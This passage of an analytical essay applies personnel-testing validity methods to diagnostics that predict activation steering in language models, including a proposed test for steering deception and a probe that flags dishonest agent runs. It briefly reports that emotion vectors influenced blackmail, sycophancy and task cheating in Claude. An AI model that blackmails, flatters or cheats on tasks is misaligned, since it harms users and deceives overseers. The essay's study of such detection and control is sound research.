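| 1 billion | 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.86 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.94 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.94 | 9 | 0.72 |

The correlation doubles from the smallest model to the largest. If the two correlations were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. But most of the rise occurs between the two smallest models, and the differences among the other four could easily be due to chance.

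Billa suggests that the diagnostic becomes more informative in larger models. Another explanation is that fewer concepts score near the minimum in larger models, which widens the spread of scores and so raises the correlation.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the diagnostic can only tell which families are off the floor. These k families rank above the rest on both measures, but the order within each group is random. For n families, the expected rank correlation is then

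ρ = 3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

With 23 families, this crude sorting gives a correlation of 0.51 when five are off the floor and 0.72 when nine are. The floor effect alone would raise the correlation by 0.21, about half the observed rise of 0.44. The diagnostic does worse than the crude sorting on the smallest model and better on the largest, so it may really have improved. But all five intervals include the value expected from the floor effect alone, so 23 families are too few to tell.

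The formula also shows that the overall correlation depends little on the concepts a user would want to steer. When nine families rank above the other 14 on both measures, the order of those nine determines only 6% of the coefficient. On Pythia-2.8B, the correlation over the nine families above 0.1 is 0.50, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.88. Billa does not give this figure for the other sizes. A fairer comparison would use the same off-floor families at every size, but the smallest model has only five.

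Other diagnostics do not consistently improve with model size. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested two sizes from each of three model families on 38 sets of questions. In each family, the rank correlation between their signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was lower in the larger model. It fell from 0.74 in Qwen 3 4B to 0.68 in Qwen 3 14B, from 0.79 in Gemma 3 4B to 0.65 in Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.68 in Llama 3.2 3B to 0.62 in Llama 3.1 8B. These drops are modest, and most of these models are larger than the Pythia models in which Billa's correlation rose. Khan and colleagues' neighbour density, however, predicted refusal steering better at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B than at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

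Steering may also become weaker or stronger as models grow. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models among three Llama 2 chat models, perhaps because the later computation in a larger model weakens the influence of the added vector. In the Pythia models, the average rise in target probability went from 0.011 to 0.037, but the 410-million-parameter model had already reached 0.038. If steering effects shrank towards zero in much larger models, concepts would differ less on the criterion, and any diagnostic would probably correlate less well with it.

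### Predicting steering in one model from another

Billa also used one model's logit-lens accuracy to predict steering in a different model. Scores from Gemma-2-2B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the effect of steering on Qwen-7B and 0.88 with the effect on Llama-8B. For scores from Qwen-1.5B, the correlations were 0.88 for Qwen-7B and 0.85 for Llama-8B. Billa therefore recommends screening concepts on a small model first. The practical guidelines in the appendix give a wider range, 0.64 to 0.88, so at least one pair of models did much worse than the four pairs in the main text.

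These correlations depend on a shared set of concepts. Some word pairs might be harder than others in every model, perhaps because of how common their words are or how natural their sentence templates sound. If every model's scores reflected that difficulty plus some noise, any model's scores would predict steering in any other model. A cross-model correlation of 0.88 shows that two models' results largely agree for these 23 pairs, but not that they would agree for new ones.

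It is also unclear how much of what the diagnostic measures is specific to the model being tested. Llama-8B's own scores predict its steering effects at 0.91, only slightly better than Gemma's scores do, and with 23 pairs that gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. If another model's activations are nearly as informative as Llama's own, simple predictors such as word frequency might be too.

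The size of the effect may differ between models even when the order of concepts stays the same. Steering towards the target continent raised its probability by 20 percentage points on Gemma and 77 on Llama-8B, a difference that a rank correlation does not measure. Billa warns that the thresholds may need adjusting for larger models.

The five original families suggest that scores agree less across models for concepts well above the floor. Analogies have the highest peak A_lin of the five on Mistral-7B but the lowest on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B. The rank correlation between Mistral's scores and Llama's is −0.10, compared with 0.80 between Gemma's and Llama's. Five families are too few for a firm conclusion, but their lowest peak on any of these models is 0.28, so any agreement between models can't be due to scores near zero. A better test would be to choose new word pairs that score above the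 floor in the small model, then steer them in a model that Billa did not use.

### Many models, three tasks

Researchers can treat each model as one data point and test which models are easy to steer on a given task. Raju (2026) did this in *The Geometric Canary* with embedding models, which convert a sentence into a list of numbers for search or comparison and do not generate text. Raju tested 69 models on artificial sentences with positive or negative sentiment. Raju also tested 35 of them on real film reviews and on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

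The main diagnostic, supervised stability, measures whether sentences with the same label have closer embeddings than sentences with different labels. It is the rank correlation, over all pairs of sentences, between embedding distance and whether the labels differ. An unsupervised version instead splits the embedding's dimensions into two random halves and measures how well the distances in one half match those in the other.

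| Diagnostic | Artificial sentences, 69 models | Film reviews, 35 models | Inference, 35 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stability | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Unsupervised stability | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

These correlations are higher than most of those across concepts, but the diagnostic and the criterion are close relatives. To measure steerability, Raju trained a probe to predict the labels and took its weights as the steering direction, ŵ. Raju then moved every embedding e along that direction and recorded the largest fall in the same probe's accuracy:

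largest drop = accuracy(e) − min over α of accuracy(e + αŵ)

with α between −2 and 2. In this experiment, successful steering means that the probe makes more mistakes. Nothing tests whether a model writes or does anything different.

With two equally common labels, a large enough shift pushes every sentence to the same side of the probe's boundary. The probe then predicts the same label every time and its accuracy falls to 50%. The size of the drop depends only on the original accuracy, so the criterion now measures how well the probe originally separated the labels. Supervised stability measures almost the same thing. Raju took the two measurements on different sentences, which prevents shared sampling error, but both still depend on how the same model arranges the same labels.

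The Fisher discriminant, a standard measure of how well groups separate, does nearly as well as supervised stability, and Procrustes alignment does slightly better on film reviews. After Raju controlled for the Fisher discriminant and another measure of separation, supervised stability still had correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 with the criterion, so it contains some extra information. Raju's tables of predictors omit the probe's ordinary accuracy, which would be an obvious further comparison.

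The failure of unsupervised stability on real text matters more for other studies. The artificial sentences come from a grammar that can produce 256 for each sentiment, so sentiment accounts for much of the variation between them. Measuring the overall arrangement of their embeddings then amounts to measuring how the embeddings represent sentiment. Real reviews also differ in topic, length and style, and the correlation falls to 0.10, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.43. The smaller set of models may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it. Billa's word pairs also use a few fixed templates, so they could have a similar weakness.

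Raju repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds, which gives 1,035 observations on the artificial sentences and 525 on each of the real datasets. But the correlations are computed across 69 and 35 models, respectively, and many of these models are closely related. Three tasks also provide little evidence about which other concepts these models represent well enough to steer. Raju calls testing models that generate text an important next step.

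### What two models need to have in common

A claim that a result carries over to another model can mean several things. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott distinguishes five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Position:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at the same stage of training.
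- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they have a similar geometric arrangement in the models' weights or activations.

Diagnostics can differ in what must carry over to a new model. Billa's advice to steer at the layer with the highest A_lin only requires the link between the diagnostic and steering to hold in the new model. A rule to steer four layers before the end would also require the relevant computation to happen in the same place.

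Trott's case study shows how far these can diverge. Trott looked for attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens, that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that differ only in their random seed. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of attention each head gave to the previous token.

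These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in models of every size. The curves for different seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those for different sizes at 0.95. Any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate highly, so the shared timing is more informative than the exact coefficients. The layer where the heads formed varied more. In the smallest model, it was usually layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. If a simple component can form in different layers in models that differ only in their seed, its layer number in one model is a poor guide to its location in a larger one. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions.

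Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested correspondence of function directly by moving tools from one model to another. They used 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then used the map to convert a refusal direction, a direction for recognizing correct answers and a sentiment probe. Recovery compares the carried tool with the second model's own:

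recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

where E is the effect of each tool and E₀ is the result without one.

The transferred refusal direction recovered 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction when the map was fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's data raised this to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. The difference in model size hardly mattered, since a direction from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the effect of Llama-3.1-70B's own direction, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%.

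This is good evidence that models of very different sizes represent refusal in corresponding ways. It does not show that refusal will be steerable in a new model, because Armstrong and colleagues calculated recovery only for models in which the native direction already worked. This is a form of range restriction called selection on the criterion. For example, they left out Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful prompts before any steering.

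The strength and layer settings carried over less well than the directions. For each model, Armstrong and colleagues measured the smallest strength, relative to the typical length of the model's activations, at which its own refusal direction made it refuse half of a set of harmless requests. Llama-3.1-70B needed twice the relative strength of Llama-3.2-1B, and Qwen2.5-72B needed four times that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gemma-2-27B needed only a quarter of the relative strength of Gemma-2-2B. The refusal direction worked halfway through most models, but in Qwen2.5-72B it worked only three-quarters of the way through.

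They also propose a diagnostic for whether a tool will transfer, based on how well the map's prompts cover the tool's direction, δ. They break δ into components and multiply each by s/(s + λ), where s is how much the prompts vary along that component and λ is a constant from the fitting procedure. The coverage score is the length of the resulting vector divided by the length of δ. The score tracks recovery across more than 16,000 runs, but these runs are combinations of model pairs, maps and random seeds for only three kinds of tool, so they provide little evidence about how well the score would track recovery for deception.

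Some researchers would object that interpretability only needs to explain individual models. Trott calls this the "idiographic" view, after the term for research on single cases. A doctor can read one patient's scan without a theory of all patients, and an auditor may care about only one deployed model. Automated tools could also make it practical to study every new model from scratch. Trott replies that the field aims for general findings, and that without them researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope those models stop changing. Even with full automation, they would need a theory to describe how models resemble one another.

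The objection is partly right for diagnostics, because someone who validates a diagnostic on the model they intend to steer can ignore every other model. But they still have to generalize from the concepts they tested to untested ones. They also have to run the steering experiments that the diagnostic was supposed to replace, and repeat them for each new version of the model.

### Evidence from frontier models

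The closest thing to a validity coefficient for a frontier model comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over short stories about a character who feels it, then subtracted the average over all the emotions.

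They then asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating devised for chess players. The diagnostic for each emotion was the correlation between how strongly the activities activated that emotion's vector and their Elo scores. It was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". The criterion was the average change in Elo score when they steered with the vector while Claude read about an activity. Steering with "blissful" raised the score by 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

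Over 35 emotions, the diagnostic and the criterion correlated at 0.85, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.92. This shows that an internal measurement that takes little compute can predict steering in a frontier model. But 0.85 probably overstates how well it would predict steering for a typical emotion, because Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 35 to include both positive and negative correlations with preference. If the diagnostic's standard deviation over all 171 emotions were two-thirds of its value over the 35, the correlation would fall to 0.73 under the Case II formula.

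The emotions are also far from independent, because their vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. The result might largely reflect that pleasant emotions make activities more attractive and unpleasant ones make them less so. A harder test would rank the pleasant emotions among themselves. The study also found that emotion vectors influence blackmail, sycophancy and cheating on tasks, but the 0.85 figure concerns only stated preferences.

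Billa cites this study by Sofroniew and colleagues as support for linear steering at frontier scale, and it does support that. When they applied the output layer to the emotion vectors, the highest-scoring words usually matched the emotion. But they did not test whether logit-lens accuracy predicts which emotions steer well.

Smaller models share much of this structure. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B and found that the main axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models. The second axis, which reflects how intense or calm an emotion is, was less stable. In their models, its correlation with human ratings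 reached 0.45 with stories written by one model but stayed below 0.21 with stories written by the other. These studies compare how the vectors are arranged, so they do not show whether a diagnostic predicts steering equally well in each model.

Models can also arrange concepts similarly but differ in a way that matters for the logit lens. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell compared Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The correlation with pleasantness was between 0.71 and 0.78 at every size. Hollowell then applied the output layer to each emotion vector and checked where the emotion's own word ranked among 256,000 tokens. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical word was in the top 10,000 from the first layer. In the 27B model, it started near chance and entered the top 10,000 only at layer 23, halfway through the network.

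Being in the top 10,000 is a much looser criterion than ranking first, which A_lin requires. Size may also not be why the 27B model differs, because Google trained it from scratch but trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one. Still, testing only the 2B and 9B models would have led to the wrong prediction for 27B. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) also reports that above a certain size, the components that Qwen2.5 models use to recall facts abruptly collapse into a single bottleneck. Tests on two or three models below that size would miss the change.

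Results from the tested models are therefore hard to extrapolate to deployed ones. Billa's tests across concepts stop at 8 billion parameters, and Bhattarai and Alhanai's stop at 14 billion. Llama 3.3 70B, which companies already deploy, is nearly nine times the size of Billa's largest model. Sofroniew and colleagues do not give the size or number of layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the ratio for that model is unknown. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

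According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), open-source steering libraries do not yet support large models that run across several processors. Lack of access to model weights is a harder limit. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) compared the behaviour of six frontier models but could not probe or steer four of them without their weights, and studied the internals of only one, Llama 3.3 70B. In that model, adding a direction to the activations raised the rate of a target behaviour from 0% to 86%, while adding a random direction had no effect.

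When prompts pressed six models to reveal their reasoning, GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of 100 items. The other five models never did this. This behaviour set one model apart more clearly than any other, but only OpenAI has GPT-5's weights, so only OpenAI could test an internal diagnostic for it.

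## What employment testing learned about carrying validity to a new setting

Outsiders who can't test a diagnostic on a frontier model have to rely on results from other models. Small employers have long had a similar problem, because a firm that hires ten people a year can't check whether a test predicts job performance there. Psychologists used to believe that such a firm couldn't rely on other firms' results. From the late 1970s many came to believe that it could, and psychologists now disagree about how strong the evidence for this is.

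### Pooling many small studies

For much of the twentieth century, a test might predict performance well in one firm and poorly in another, even when the jobs looked alike. Psychologists concluded that validity depended on the situation, so every employer needed its own study. In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from the studies themselves. Most were small, so their correlations would differ by chance. The correlations also differed because the staff's scores varied more widely in some studies than in others, and supervisors rated performance more reliably in some than in others.

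Suppose six firms each give the same test to 75 employees and find correlations with performance of 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.45. With 75 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level, so three firms would conclude that the test works and the other three that it doesn't.

Schmidt and Hunter's method compares the variance of these correlations with the variance that chance alone would produce. The average correlation, r̄, is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0148. With n people in each study, the variance expected from chance is

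σ²_e = (1 − r̄²)² / (n − 1) = 0.879/74 = 0.0119

Chance therefore accounts for 80% of the variance. The remaining 0.0030 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.054. If the supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.60, dividing both the average validity and this standard deviation by √0.60 gives 0.32 and 0.07. On these figures, about 80% of similar firms would have a validity between 0.23 and 0.41. A seventh firm could reasonably use the test without its own study, although six studies are too few to estimate the variance well. Psychologists call this approach validity generalization.

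The same calculation can be done for a diagnostic, using Khan and colleagues' correlations between neighbour density and the strength needed to steer refusal. Across their eight combinations of model, layer and dictionary, the average correlation, weighted by the number of features, is −0.20. Chance explains only about 20% of the variance in these correlations. After removing that share, the standard deviation is 0.16, so about 80% of similar conditions would have a correlation between −0.41 and 0.00. Most of the variation beyond chance comes from Qwen, where the correlation was positive. Without Qwen, chance would explain 68% of the variance. These figures are rough because there are only eight conditions and several share a model. Still, they give a user little reason to trust neighbour density in a new model family.

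The method can also make validity look too general. Billa's five correlations over word pairs, from 0.86 to 0.91, vary only about a fifth as much as chance would predict for studies with 23 concepts each. But the formula for that prediction assumes that each study draws its own sample, and Billa reused nearly the same word pairs, so the small variation does not show that the diagnostic works equally well in every model.

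### A correction that was too large

In a 1998 summary of what predicts job performance, since cited more than 6,500 times, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that the true figure is closer to 0.31.

The 0.51 came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service ran over several decades. For jobs of medium complexity, the average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for restricted range raised it to 0.51. Hunter had no scores for applicants, so he pooled the workers from all the jobs and used the spread of their scores as the spread for each job's applicants. By this estimate, the standard deviation of scores among a job's workers was 0.67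 times that among its applicants.

Sackett and colleagues considered this implausible because of how the studies were run. About 80% were concurrent studies, which test people who already have the job. In the others, applicants took the test but employers never saw the scores. Nobody was hired because of their score, so hiring could narrow the range of scores only indirectly, through some other measure. If that measure correlated at 0.5 with the test and a firm hired 30% of its applicants, the standard deviation would fall only to 0.90 of its original value. To reach 0.67, the measure would have to correlate at about 0.8 with the test, and the firm would have to hire only one applicant in 20. In 264 later studies of the same test battery, the ratio of the standard deviations was 0.94.

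Removing the range correction lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.36. Including jobs of every complexity, the later studies and two European meta-analyses lowers it further, to 0.31. When Sackett and colleagues assumed the most indirect range restriction they considered plausible on average, the estimate rose only to 0.34, or to 0.36 if they also assumed less reliable ratings.

They found similar mistakes elsewhere. One European meta-analysis raised a correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, partly by taking a correction for range restriction from a minority of studies and applying it to all of them, although 78% were concurrent, meaning they tested people already in the job. Some researchers estimated range restriction from the share of applicants hired, which assumes that employers chose only by test score. In data from 174 American colleges, this method overstates the restriction. The colleges offered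 places to 62% of applicants on average. If they had chosen only by scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, the standard deviation among all applicants would have been 1.54 times that among enrolled students. The actual ratio was 1.2. One meta-analysis of job knowledge tests took its correction from a paper that had assumed the numbers to illustrate the method.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe these flaws as previously unnoticed. They had used the same methods in their own research and taught them to students. In the revised ranking of predictors, ability tests fell from joint second in the 1998 summary to joint fifth, and structured interviews came first, with a validity of 0.42.

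To judge how well a test will work in a new setting, an employer needs to know how much its validity varies as well as its average. In the revised estimates, matching people's interests to the job has an average validity of 0.24, but the true validity varies so much that it would be below −0.08 in about a tenth of settings. For ability tests, it would be below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings, so they are more likely to be of some use in a new firm.

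### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected for range restriction. They point out that the lack of a figure for the spread among applicants does not show that the range was unrestricted. They would use the spread among applicants nationally, reduced by about 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike. They also cite earlier work in which the standard deviation among staff was typically about 0.70 times that among applicants for ability scores, but more than 0.90 times for personality scores, so it would be wrong to apply one rule to every predictor.

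The critics also cite predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later. If range restriction were much stronger in these studies than in concurrent ones, their uncorrected correlations should be lower, but older meta-analyses found the two about equal. The critics add that employers increasingly compare new versions of a test with old ones, such as a game-based ability test with a written one. If the two versions correlate highly, selecting people on the old one can greatly restrict the range of scores on the new one. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it was rare in the studies they reviewed.

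The critics are right that zero correction is also an assumption. Even so, a larger correction would probably not restore the old estimate. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of only 0.16, or 0.22 after correction. Hunter's corrections for unreliable ratings and restricted range would raise the 0.16 to about 0.30. The drop in the observed correlation suggests that a validity estimate can go out of date, perhaps because jobs or ways of measuring performance have changed.

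The dispute is a reason not to borrow a range correction from another study when validating a diagnostic. Khan and colleagues' filter probably lowered their correlation, while Sofroniew and colleagues' choice of emotions probably raised theirs, so no single correction would suit both.

### What the testing standards ask for

Three American associations, including the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), have jointly published the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing since 1966. The latest edition dates from 2014 and, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, has been free to read since 2021. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people preparing a new edition, and AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments in 2026. The Society for Industrial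 and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes a more specific guide for employment tests, the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. Its fifth edition (2018) appears to be the latest and is consistent with the 2014 Standards.

Both documents treat validity as a property of a particular use of a test, rather than of the test itself. Researchers therefore have to state the intended use of the scores and the population the conclusions cover. The criterion has to reflect what matters in the job. If supervisors give high ratings mainly to people they like, a test that predicts those ratings may predict performance poorly.

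Researchers who correct a correlation should report both the corrected and uncorrected values, along with the method and statistics they used for the correction. If they used the results to choose a test's questions or weights, they should check the final test on new data or estimate how much its validity would drop there.

An employer who relies on someone else's validity study needs evidence that its findings apply to the employer's own job. A job analysis can show that the job studied and the employer's job involve similar work and attract similar applicants. A meta-analysis can also provide support if its tests, jobs and criteria are comparable to the employer's. Another approach, synthetic validity, divides a job into components, such as handling complaints or checking figures, and combines evidence about how well the test predicts performance on each one.

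### A claim about steering deception

The claim "this diagnostic predicts whether a deception direction can be steered" does not specify the model, the forms of deception, the steering method or how large an effect counts as success. A testable version might be that, in Llama 3.3 70B, a score above 0.5 predicts that a difference-of-averages vector will reduce the rate of lying by at least 20 percentage points. It would cover lies about the model's goals and past actions, and allow ordinary accuracy to fall by at most two points. These numbers are invented, but a user would need real ones to decide whether to trust the diagnostic.

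The table compares the published evidence with the five requirements.

| Requirement | Steering ordinary concepts | Steering deception |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and population | Partly met: studies usually state a use but rarely a population | Not met: no agreed list of forms of deception |
| Relevant criterion | Partly met: token probabilities or rated answers | Not met: correct labels are hard to establish |
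| Corrected and uncorrected correlations | Partly met: mostly uncorrected, with few standard deviations | Not met: apparently no correlation over many forms of deception |
| Cross-validation | Met by some, including Fan and colleagues | Not met: held-out tests concern detection |
| Grounds for transporting validity | Partly met for moving between models | Not met |

Hundia and colleagues come closer than the table suggests, because two of their five behaviours, sycophancy and hallucination, resemble deception in some ways.

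It would be hard to justify carrying validity over from word pairs to deception by arguing that the two are similar. An equivalent of job analysis would compare what steering has to do in each case. For "Europe" and "Asia", it only has to raise the probability of one word, but for deception it may have to change a whole answer.

Synthetic validity might be more practical. Researchers could test a diagnostic separately on whether steering changes what a model treats as true, what it expects the listener to believe, and whether it reports its own actions accurately. They would still need some tests on deception itself, because components that respond to steering separately may not respond when they operate together.

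### When few directions can be steered

Even a diagnostic with a high correlation can lead to poor decisions if few directions can be steered. Suppose steering counts as a success when it raises the target's probability by at least four percentage points. Of Billa's 24 Gemma families, 12 have a peak A_lin above 0.1. Steering succeeds for seven of those and for none of the other 12. A user who trusted every score above 0.1 would be right 58% of the time.

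Now suppose the same threshold is used on 1,000 new concepts, of which only 5% can be steered. If it again catches every success and wrongly accepts five out of 17 failures, the results would be:

| | Steering works | Steering fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_lin above 0.1 | 50 | 279 | 329 |
| A_lin at or below 0.1 | 0 | 671 | 671 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 329 recommended concepts, or 15%, can be steered. The diagnostic separates successes from failures as well as before, but there are now many more failures for it to wrongly accept. The share of failures it wrongly accepts is also uncertain, since it was estimated from 17 concepts. The 95% interval for that share is 13% to 53%, so between 9% and 28% of recommendations would be correct, even if the diagnostic never missed a success.

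Employment psychologists have long accounted for this problem. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing how many of the people a firm hires will succeed, given a test's validity, the share of applicants hired and the share who could do the job. The same calculation works for concepts if both scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.86, if half of all concepts can be steered, nearly all of the top-scoring tenth can be. If only one concept in 20 can be steered, about 40% of the top tenth can be. With a correlation of 0.69, the lower end of the interval for Billa's Gemma result, that 40% falls to 28%.

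Whether 15% or 40% is good enough depends on the decision. In the table's example, a researcher looking for concepts to steer could skip 671 of the 1,000 experiments without missing a success. But a company that concluded from a high score, without running the experiment, that it could suppress a model's deception would usually be wrong.

Detectors have a similar problem when the condition they look for is rare. Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in simulated agent work. If the scores for honest and dishonest runs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs would catch about 79% of dishonest ones. Among 100,000 runs with 100 dishonest ones, it would raise about 79 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only 7% of the alarms would be correct, so the flagged runs would need a second check.

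### How interpretability papers word their claims

A reader deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic may also have to correct for how papers describe their results. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. They sorted the evidence and the wording into three levels: an association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. For example, being able to read a concept from the activations with a probe is an association. Saying that the model "encodes" the concept suggests more, so they placed that wording at the third level.

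The wording of 53.5% of the claims (interval 44% to 63%) could imply a higher level than the method supported. For 12.4% of claims, the gap was two levels. Such gaps were almost as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so a lack of space does not explain them. The average rate was 64% in papers that search for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, and 35% in applied work.

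These percentages depend on debatable rules. Joshi and colleagues gave a hedged claim such as "may encode" the same level as an unhedged one, and many researchers use "encodes" only to mean that a probe can read the information. Excluding 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional wording, such as "the circuit", lowers the rate to 47%. A language model did most of the initial annotation. Seven models then classified all the claims independently and agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Joshi and colleagues call their work a pilot study and warn against using it as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

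The audit is still useful for the deception claim. A diagnostic only has to predict whether steering will work, so an association is the right type of evidence if it holds for the concepts in question. Calling a vector a "deception direction" requires more evidence. Joshi and colleagues explain that successful steering shows a vector can control behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction to represent the concept. The vector might combine several concepts or work through a shortcut specific to the test prompts. For example, a vector that makes a model more cautious might reduce lying without having much to do with deception.

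The audit's score does not measure how far a paper generalizes its result. A paper could correctly describe its result as a correlation and still extend it from 24 hand-picked concepts to all concepts. The 53.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers overstate how widely a diagnostic applies.

### Human questionnaires that passed the usual checks

Jung and colleagues' study, which gave models questionnaires written to measure sexism, racism and morality in people, shows why a diagnostic has to be tested against the outcome it is meant to predict. The questionnaires passed several of the usual checks. When the researchers rephrased the questions, most models answered about as consistently as 150 people did. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, but with 17 models the interval around the correlation of 0.47 runs from −0.03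 to 0.78.

When the answer options were listed in reverse order, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism questions, and Llama 3.1 8B to only 28% of the racism questions. The scores also didn't match behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its reference letters for women contained many words such as "warm", which can put women at a disadvantage in hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

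The questionnaires failed here, but comparing scores with behaviour, as the testing profession does, revealed the problem. Some of the profession's other methods are harder to apply to language models. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis, which is used to look for common causes behind people's answers, because it needs a sample of individuals and it is unclear what a sample of language models would be. Agreement between measures is easier to check but can mislead, as the questionnaires did.
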